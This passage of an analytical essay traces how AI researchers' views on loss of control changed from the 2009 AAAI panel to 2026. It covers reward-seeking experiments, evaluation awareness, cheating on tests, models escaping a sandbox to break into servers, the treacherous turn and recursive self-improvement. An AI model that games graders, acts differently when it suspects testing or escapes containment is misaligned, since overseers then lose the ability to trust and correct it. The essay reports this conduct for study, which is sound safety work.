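The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen asked what engineers should do once machines make more decisions than anyone can supervise. Their book *Moral Machines* (2009) distinguishes two ways for a machine to behave well. In "operational morality", the designers make all the moral choices in advance, as when a gunmaker fits a childproof catch. In "functional morality", the machine weighs some of a situation's moral features.

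Designers can rely on the first approach only while they can foresee the situations a machine will meet. The book therefore considers how to give machines some moral judgement, either by programming principles into them or by letting them learn from experience, and favours a mixture of the two. It also predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe within a few years, but presented this as a reason to start work, not as a sign that machines would take over.

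Better moral judgement in machines would reduce the harm they do, but it could also weaken people's control over them. As machines make fewer bad judgements, people have less reason to check them and are less prepared when one judges badly.

Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in a blog post, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that no machine ethics researchers attended the AAAI panel's meeting at Asilomar. The panel discussed legal liability and rules of conduct for machines without the people who worked most directly on such rules.

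### A handover at 41,000 feet

Horvitz's example of a failed handover, China Airlines flight 006, involved opacity and dependence but no AI. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes the flight in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). On 19 February 1985 the aircraft was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines pushed harder than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the plane to the right.

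A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further left to keep the wings level.

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | Almost level |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Almost level, but starting to roll right |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | Banked 23° to the right |
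| 10:14:50 | 20° left | Banked 64° to the right |

The plane flew almost level for more than a minute while the autopilot used up its remaining ability to hold it there. The captain was busy with the engine and the falling airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the plane rolled right over and dived. It fell to about 9,500 feet in less than two and a half minutes.

The problem was partly visible while the autopilot was flying, because the wheel in front of the captain had turned by more than 20 degrees. The manual told pilots to centre the wheel with the rudder before taking over. The investigators blamed the captain's failure to monitor the instruments, and counted over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. They also concluded that during the dive the crew couldn't believe the instruments showing which way up the plane was, though these were probably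 working. The captain regained control after the plane came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon.

Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries. The crew then switched the autopilot back on for the descent into San Francisco, and it worked satisfactorily.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The panel had recommended research on verifying complex software, partly to avoid surprises. On 6 May 2010, nine months after its interim report, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The programs that together produced this surprise had mostly worked as intended.

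The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary, which gives this sequence:

- By 2.30 p.m., fears about Greek debt had unsettled the markets. Standing offers to buy E-Minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
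- At 2.32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to match 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely fast, bought some of these contracts and soon began passing contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds to 2.45.27 they traded more than 27,000, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
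- Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, and the price dropped 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.
- At 2.45.28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. More buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover.

The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. To see why this is dangerous, suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times within a minute. If the program always sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, its sales settle at 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09*h*) a minute. That is about 990 if each contract changes hands once, 1,640 if five times and 9,000 if ten times. If each changes hands twelve times, sales keep growing.

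The company had made a similar sale before, using a mixture of human traders and programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with 20 minutes this time.

The program was not the only cause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, while long-term sellers together had sold more than 80,000. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared that day with the previous three and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell, so the most active programs were behaving roughly as usual. SIFMA, a trade body for the securities industry, also lists illegal "spoofing" (placing orders one intends to cancel) among the causes in *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, concluded in the statement *Crash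 Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

The trouble then spread to individual shares, partly because many firms had, as a safety measure, set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, there were few buyers left. Some sales went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares.

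By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the scheme that moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

All five mechanisms were present to some degree, but speed and diffuse responsibility mattered most. No person could have decided to stop trading at 2.45.28. People kept control only because someone had written a rule for the exchange's computers in advance, and such rules work only for failures that somebody has foreseen. The market-wide pauses that regulators had also set in advance were not triggered that day.

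### Permanent or recoverable?

Most of these people feared local failures that someone could repair, or at least prevent next time. Sharkey feared civilian deaths and an arms race that would be hard to stop, and he thought a treaty could still prevent them. Arkin, Wallach and Allen treated loss of control mainly as a design problem. The accident investigators and market regulators described losses of control that lasted a few minutes.

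The exceptions were people who wrote about technology in general. Wiener thought Butler's catastrophe, the dominance of the machine, was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines improved. Joy and Moravec thought humanity might die out, though the route Joy described was mostly runaway replication, which is closer to the picture of a system that escapes. Of the texts Joy used, only Kaczynski's and Moravec's describe people permanently losing their place through ordinary delegation or trade.

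Even in 2014, Horvitz listed handovers, automated trading and weapons under separate headings from "Loss of control of AI systems". Under that heading, he mentioned a "slow, insidious course" as one way a dangerous superintelligence might arise. Few people had yet asked whether many ordinary, repairable failures could add up to a permanent one.

The case for keeping them apart was reasonable, because people did recover from the failures they had seen. But each recovery depended on something outside the failing system. The captain had a visible horizon and enough height to pull out of the dive, and the exchanges could stop trading and cancel sales. Later theories of gradual disempowerment start from the possibility that people will automate these safeguards too.

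## How did the panel's members and the studies that followed change their view?

The AAAI panel never published a final report, but Horvitz turned the one-off study into a permanent one, and former members helped run most of the later studies. Some also took public positions on loss of control.

### Horvitz's hundred-year study

Horvitz thought the panel had raised too many questions to address in a single study. In early 2014 he proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year programme of studies, and Stanford accepted that June. In the programme, called the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a standing committee with rotating members recruits a new panel every five years to report on how AI is advancing and how it affects people.

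In the founding memo, Horvitz listed 18 topics, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He wrote that some people feared the rise of superintelligences that don't act in accordance with human wishes, and had described AI systems reaching that point either through "a slow, insidious course of refinement" or by evolving faster, towards a singularity.

Horvitz's slow route differs from gradual loss of control. In his account, the machine improves slowly, but both of his routes end in a dangerous superintelligence. In the handover that Kaczynski described, people give up decisions one by one, and the machines needn't be superintelligent at any stage.

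In the 2009 interim report, Horvitz and Selman relayed the advice to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz was more open-minded in his 2014 memo, where he asked "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" and left the answer to future panels. He also asked what paths might lead to such outcomes and what research would help.

He still worried about frightening the public, though. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he asked whether fear of losing control might slow or stop important research. He expected the harm from delays in using AI to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. His main example was healthcare, where he thought slow adoption of existing methods was already causing deaths.

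Horvitz thought studies could reduce anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He didn't mention that a good study might instead show that the danger was larger than people thought, which ought to make them more anxious.

His own view probably hadn't changed much. In January 2015 he told the BBC that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligences, because he expected researchers to be proactive about how they used AI.

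### Selman on why opinion shifted

Selman described a bigger change among his colleagues. In slides for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on catastrophic risks from technology, he wrote that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years since the panel. They now saw progress as accelerating dramatically.

The main reason Selman gave was that machines were starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning that relied on something else to describe the machine's surroundings. Even Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race for Thrun's team in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once perception began to work, researchers could connect it to the older methods, and many of them became useful at about the same time. Machines' abilities can therefore jump when researchers add a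 missing part, even if no machine improves itself.

Selman listed several other reasons:

- Neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, began to succeed once computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude.
- Data collected from crowds of people gave machines a better grasp of how humans conceive of the world.
- Large engineering teams had formed, such as the one behind Watson, IBM's question-answering system.
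- Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale the field had never seen.

Selman added that researchers hadn't predicted the success of neural networks and that many had moved away from them. If experts in 2009 couldn't foresee the most important advance of the next five years, the panel had little basis for confidence about the next fifty years.

All of Selman's reasons are about the speed of progress. None is evidence that a capable machine would resist its owners, or that people would become unable to manage without it. But the sceptics of 2009 had doubted the risk mostly because progress was slow, so it was reasonable for them to worry more when it sped up.

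Selman saw "no consensus on what should be done". He again compared AI with recombinant DNA and concluded that the biologists had faced an easier problem. Their experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and physical containment had dealt with a significant part of that risk. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy as much as drones did.

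He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems. Engineers might prove that a system's behaviour stays within certain limits, or add a separate AI module to monitor it. But as Selman recognised, a proof covers only the environments that the engineers managed to describe. People who use one AI system to monitor another also need a reason to trust the monitor.

### Retelling the panel's findings

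As opinion in the field moved, the panel's members began to describe their 2009 findings differently.

| Text | Description of the panel's view |
|---|---|
| Interim report, 2009 | "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control |
| Selman's slides, about 2014 | Careful study needed, but "no high urgency for immediate action" |
| Grosz's slides, 2015 | "Differences of opinion" about loss of control |
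| Horvitz's slides, 2016 | "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" |

All four descriptions could be true of the same meeting if most members were sceptical and a few, such as McAllester, were not. But the panel comes across as mostly in agreement in the interim report and as divided in the 2016 slides.

The later accounts of the panel's findings probably contain some hindsight. Grosz wrote of differences within "the AI community", which may describe the field in 2015 as much as the panel in 2009. She also included technical surprises among the findings and gave deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, as an example. Selman admitted that researchers hadn't anticipated deep learning's success, which suggests that the example came later. Horvitz included research guidelines and "relevance of containment" among the longer-term findings, although the interim report proposes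 no guidelines.

The interim report is still the better evidence of what the panel was willing to say in public. The slides are useful mainly because they confirm that some members dissented, though neither Grosz nor Horvitz wrote how many.

### The public argument of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that AI systems do what we want them to do. Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich signed it, along with thousands of others. Their signatures are weak evidence of alarm, because the letter is mild and doesn't mention extinction or a takeover by machines. Horvitz signed it in the same month that he told the BBC he didn't expect people to lose control.

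The research agenda that came with the letter went further. In it, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark sorted the work into verification, validity, security and control. They used "control" to mean whether people can still fix a system after they have built it wrongly and switched it on. Horvitz had asked in his memo whether loss of control was possible. Within months, the three researchers cited the memo to show that the question was a proper subject for study and to support work on prevention.

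Later that year Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI, set out his position with Horvitz in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a short essay in the magazine of the main society for computer scientists. Unlike the interim report, the essay gave a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Dietterich and Horvitz thought the idea ran counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

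For example, a computer that finds a delivery company's shortest round trip through ten towns by checking every order must compare about 181,000 routes. With twenty towns, it must compare about 61 million billion. A computer that can check a thousand times as many routes in the same time can handle only twelve towns instead of ten. For problems like this, a large gain in computing power brings a small gain in results, and a machine that improves itself would face the same limit.

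The argument from complexity is serious, but it applies to perfect answers. Approximate methods quickly find very good routes through thousands of towns, and a machine doesn't need perfect plans to out-think people, who face the same limits with slower brains. Complexity is a reason to doubt that intelligence can grow without end, but we can infer little from it about how far above the human level the growth would stop. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves accepted that self-design might produce significant jumps in ability.

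They also recognized that a system needn't be especially intelligent to do great harm if people gave it control of weapons or a large part of the financial markets without careful oversight. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", though they judged the risk very small and far off. They saw more urgent problems in software bugs, attacks by hackers, machines that follow instructions too literally, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and the effects of AI on jobs.

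In 2009 the aim of explaining the low likelihood was to make people comfortable. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz had barely changed their estimate of the risk, but they gave considerably better advice, which was that the low likelihood shouldn't stop the research.

Other members took different views. McAllester wrote in a 2014 blog post that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would come, and proposed giving each advanced system the mission of serving one particular person within the law. Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

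Ng's comparison works if the problem is far off and people will have plenty of time to solve it once it gets close. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Companies were trying to build human-level AI, but nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. Ng's remark also concerns only machines that turn evil, so it doesn't apply to people who become dependent on machines that behave well.

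### AI100 in 2016 and 2021

Five of the 17 members of AI100's first study panel had served on the AAAI panel: Peter Stone (the study panel's chair), Etzioni, Kraus, Tambe and David Parkes. The overlap was greater on AI100's first standing committee, where four of the seven members had served on the AAAI panel: Grosz (the committee's chair), Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell. The 2016 report was therefore not an independent check on the AAAI panel's opinions.

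Its scope was also narrow. The standing committee asked for an account of daily life in a typical North American city up to 2030. The study panel chose eight areas, including transport, healthcare, education and entertainment. Loss of control, which had been one of Horvitz's 18 topics, was not among them.

The study panel saw "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat to humanity from AI, the scenario Horvitz called the "Rise of the Machines" in his slides. It added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future.

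The finding that AI posed no "imminent" threat was easy to defend in 2016, but it covered only the near future, and people who quoted it as a general all-clear were stretching it. The remark about goals is more useful because it gives people something they could watch for. However, it applies only to the scenario of a single system escaping, since people can also become dependent on software that has no goals of its own. The same report predicted that cities and federal agencies would rely heavily on AI in policing and criminal justice by 2030. The study panel worried that this would lead to bias and unjustified surveillance, but it didn't treat the reliance itself as a threat to control.

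The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021. Stone now chaired the standing committee. According to Brown University (2021), he valued the report's close link with the first report and its set of questions for later panels to answer again every five years. Law professor Gillian Hadfield said that the 2016 report "only briefly addressed risks and challenges" and that its successor had "a much greater concern" about them (quoted in ActuIA, 2021).

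Most of this new concern was about systems already in use. The pressing dangers the study panel listed included disinformation, unfair decisions in courts and hospitals, and the belief that technology can solve any social problem. These involve some loss of control by the people affected. A defendant, for example, can hardly challenge a risk score that nobody in court can explain. But the panel did not predict that society as a whole would lose the ability to correct its machines.

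Sonenberg and Walsh (2021), two of the people involved, wrote that the second report let readers see where AI was heading, because two points define a line. That line did not predict ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 14 months later.

Selman's slides listed common sense among the important unknowns and gave this sentence as a test: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that "it" is the table, because they know how balls and tables behave. Seven years later, the 2021 study panel still thought AI was unlikely to acquire such reasoning, but large language models soon proved it wrong, as SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford* recounts. Machines' lack of common sense was therefore no longer a reason to feel safe.

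### The extinction statement and the 2025 survey

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed it. Ng, who did not sign, wrote that he didn't see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

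Of the well-known members, Horvitz seems to have moved furthest. In 2009 he helped write that the panel was sceptical of large-scale loss of control, and in 2015 he still didn't expect it to happen. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked extinction by AI with nuclear war as something governments should work to prevent. He needn't have thought extinction likely to sign it, because even a small chance can justify a high priority. The statement also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so it covers a terrorist using AI to design a virus as well as an AI system escaping human control.

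In 2024 Horvitz, Stone, Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith published a set of recommendations, *Now, Later, and Lasting*. All but Conitzer had been on the AAAI panel. The four regretted the growing split between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term effects, and argued that both concerns are critically important. This was a change from the 2009 panel, which had wanted to turn the public's attention back to shorter-term problems.

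In March 2025 the AAAI published the report of another presidential panel, on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, the association's president, led it, and Dietterich, Selman, Stone and Tambe were among its members. This time the panel also surveyed the wider field. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics and just over half from North America. On artificial general intelligence (AGI), the main results were:

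| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |
| An acceptable balance of risk and benefit should take priority over pursuing AGI directly | 77% |
| Opposed to halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems | 70% |
| AGI systems developed by private companies should be publicly owned | 82% |

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the figures on AGI come from only some of the 475, probably those most interested in it. Even so, the survey is better evidence about ordinary researchers than anything available in 2009.

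The finding about a halt is the most relevant to control. A clear majority opposed a halt, but up to 30 per cent of respondents were willing to stop one of their field's oldest projects, or at least didn't reject the idea. Like the sceptics of 2009, the 76 per cent who doubted that scaling would be enough were questioning whether a method would work. Their doubt doesn't indicate whether people could control the resulting system if another method succeeded.

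### AI100's third report

AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Its panel of 12, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Wooldridge had also served on the AAAI's 2025 panel, and Walsh on AI100's 2021 panel. None of these four had been on the 2008–09 panel, but McIlraith, who had, chairs AI100's standing committee, according to AI100's website.

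*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main findings. None mentions loss of control by name. The closest is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and the panel added that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. Another finding is that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk, both because people can abuse AI and because powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. In 2009 the chairs had worried only about abuse, by criminals with clever malware.

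According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the panel's report describes how two OpenAI models left the isolated environment of a hacking test in July and broke into another company's servers, though nobody had told them to. Infobae concludes that the science-fiction risks are already happening. The panel's own word, "emerging", is more accurate, because the models escaped the test environment but didn't gain lasting power over anyone.

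Other parts of the report better fit the view that people lose control gradually. The panel found that in active conflicts, armed forces had already allowed lethal attacks without a person making the decision, and it called for new rules of combat. It also cited a 2025 experiment in which people could delegate a task to an AI system by giving it a general goal, such as making more money. The share who acted honestly fell from 95 per cent to as little as 12 per cent.

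The experiment is good evidence that diffuse responsibility can let people who would feel uncomfortable about lying ask for more money and leave the lying to a machine. The participants had not lost control, since any of them could have chosen a different goal. But people who prefer not to know how a machine gets its results are unlikely to supervise it closely, and most proposals for keeping control rely on close supervision.

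The panel also found that a small number of American and Chinese organisations were developing the most advanced AI, and that the public had little say in a technology that was changing billions of lives. It wanted people to treat the direction of AI as a collective choice rather than as inevitable. Its members admitted that their predecessors hadn't foreseen ChatGPT, and warned readers to expect as many surprises in the next five years if the pace continued.

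## How has the idea of one system escaping control changed since 2009?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined the arguments of the previous decade and brought them to a wide audience. Its central idea is the "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom had already described a world with a single power at the top, and the book explains how one AI project might become that power.

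The explanation depends on the length of the takeoff, a system's rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He compared these times with the usual gap between rival technology projects, which he put at a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

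Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to produce one winner and a slow one to produce several powerful systems, because a slow takeoff gives rivals more time to respond. If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, it finishes before its rival starts. But if takeoff lasts ten years, the two overlap for nine and a half, during which the rival can copy the leader's methods, steal its code or ask a government to step in. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

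Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the worry that a weak system might fake good behaviour until it was strong. In his account, the system behaves better as it gets cleverer, because it better understands what its owners want to see. A company that judged the system's safety by its track record would then be most confident just before that record stopped predicting its behaviour.

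People still use these arguments, but they now picture a different kind of machine. Bostrom's main candidate for a fast takeoff was a "seed AI" that could improve its own design, much like the self-rewriting program in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but AI companies went on to build something else.

### From written code to trained models

Programmers still write code for an AI model, but the code mostly sets up a neural network and trains it. The model's abilities are in its weights, billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Training works roughly as follows:

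1. The model produces an output, such as the next word of a text or a solution to a programming problem.
2. An automatic process scores the output.
3. The training program changes each weight slightly, in the direction that would have raised the score.
4. The process repeats an enormous number of times.

A model made this way can't easily rewrite itself overnight. Even if it could read all its weights, it would be in much the same position as a neuroscientist with a list of every connection in a brain. To become much more capable, it would normally have to help train a successor, which takes experiments, many chips, and weeks or months. This makes a takeoff within hours less likely, but quick gains are still possible because engineers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to think.

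Training also changes how a system might come to have the wrong goal. In many of the older stories, programmers write down a bad goal and the machine pursues it faithfully. Training rewards behaviour without anyone having to write down a goal, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. One game-playing program earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and its designers couldn't see the mistake until somebody moved the coin.

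Yudkowsky's story about the army program that learned to recognise cloudy weather already illustrated this problem. He also feared that researchers would accumulate methods that worked without knowing why, and this is largely what happened. Unlike the army program, which sorted photographs and could not plan, current models can work towards a result for hours.

### Models that learn to please their grader

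Training might accidentally give a model the goal of getting a high score from its grader, the process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks a high score behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend, so developers can't tell the two apart with ordinary tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate them. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader, then checked whether its behaviour changed too.

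They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

gap = (rate of compact lists when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

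A positive gap means the model's answers follow the grader's preference rather than the users'. The choice between lists and loops is a matter of style, so neither answer is better. The researchers used documents instead of telling the model what the grader liked, because a capable model might identify such an instruction as a test and fit its answers to the testers' apparent wishes.

To check the method, they first trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly favored the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed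 much less.

In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so, in about 300 runs for each figure:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, which suggests that they did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and it then nearly always kept its promise. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on expecting a reward, which is a poor basis for trusting a model in situations that nobody grades.

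The experiment covers a few kinds of coding task, and the public versions of o3 had been through safety training. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that does so to keep its developers from modifying it, which matters a great deal for the argument about escape. A model that only seeks high scores resembles Omohundro's chess robot that increases the number in its "games won" register. It is unreliable, but it needn't have any plans beyond the next score. A model that seeks approval to protect some other goal fits Bostrom's description of the treacherous turn. Højmark and colleagues have good evidence that training can instil goals nobody intended, but the evidence so far doesn't show that those goals include power.

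### Models that suspect a test

A treacherous turn requires a system that can tell when people are testing it. In 2014 this ability was speculative, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, now treats it as a practical problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

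One of the models the institute tested was Claude Mythos 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

To interpret this number, we need to know how often the model has the same thought in its ordinary work. If it does so 96 per cent of the time, it can't tell tests from real use, and any habit of behaving well when watched should carry over. If it does so only 5 per cent of the time, testers are mostly seeing how it behaves when it suspects it is being watched. The model may also consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

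Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings during automated safety audits and scored how far a suspicion of being tested had shaped its actions. The suspicion affected a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

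In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

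The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, so peralice called it very tentative. There is also an innocent explanation. A sentence about measuring behaviour is a strong hint that cheating is unwelcome, and a conscientious employee might respond to it in the same way. But under either explanation, anyone relying on an announced test would have found only about a fifth of the cheating.

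### Self-improvement as AI research

A trained model can't simply edit itself, so people now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI does the research that produces better AI. This happens gradually inside companies, with people still involved. Hyperdimensional's commentary *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says the change is unlikely to come as one recognisable event.

AI companies are openly pursuing self-improving AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company acknowledged that it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement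 safely.

That month Anthropic published an estimate of how far the process had gone. It used a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI does none of the work, to 5, where no human is involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it reached level 5.

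Anthropic based the estimate on its own records, including staff messages. There is no standard method for such estimates. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done.

In a harder test in October, Epoch AI asked AI systems to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the systems had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI systems could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

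The two results are compatible. Most research work consists of writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, and an AI system can lead a lot of that without having an original idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that by October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success varied by type of task. They completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

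Other tests also suggest that AI does best where success is easy to measure. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and left more than half of their budget unspent. However, the test covered only two papers, and the original authors knew that an AI had written the attempts. In an Anthropic study, by contrast, AI agents beat the methods that experienced people had proposed for correcting specific faults in a model, on average within six hours (The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*). Those agents could check each attempt against a benchmark.

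A simple calculation shows how much the remaining human work matters. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74 per cent as long, so it would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, Claude would also have to make the 64 per cent on which it merely collaborates go 1.6 times as fast. (This treats each share of the work as a share of the time it takes.)

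METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. But readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

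An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up in research to keep growing, so doubling the speed of research is not enough. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the speed-up may keep growing because METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it, though the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work than the best-known forecasts imply, but he had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. The companies have not made enough information public to settle this disagreement.

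The important change for control is that a system would act on its successor instead of on itself. If a model with a slightly wrong goal helps to train its successor, the successor may inherit the fault. Anthropic has warned that rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted by The Decoder). But an AI system with goals of its own would face the alignment problem too, because a more capable successor might not share those goals. Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot suggests that the system might then avoid building a successor.

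### Thousands of copies

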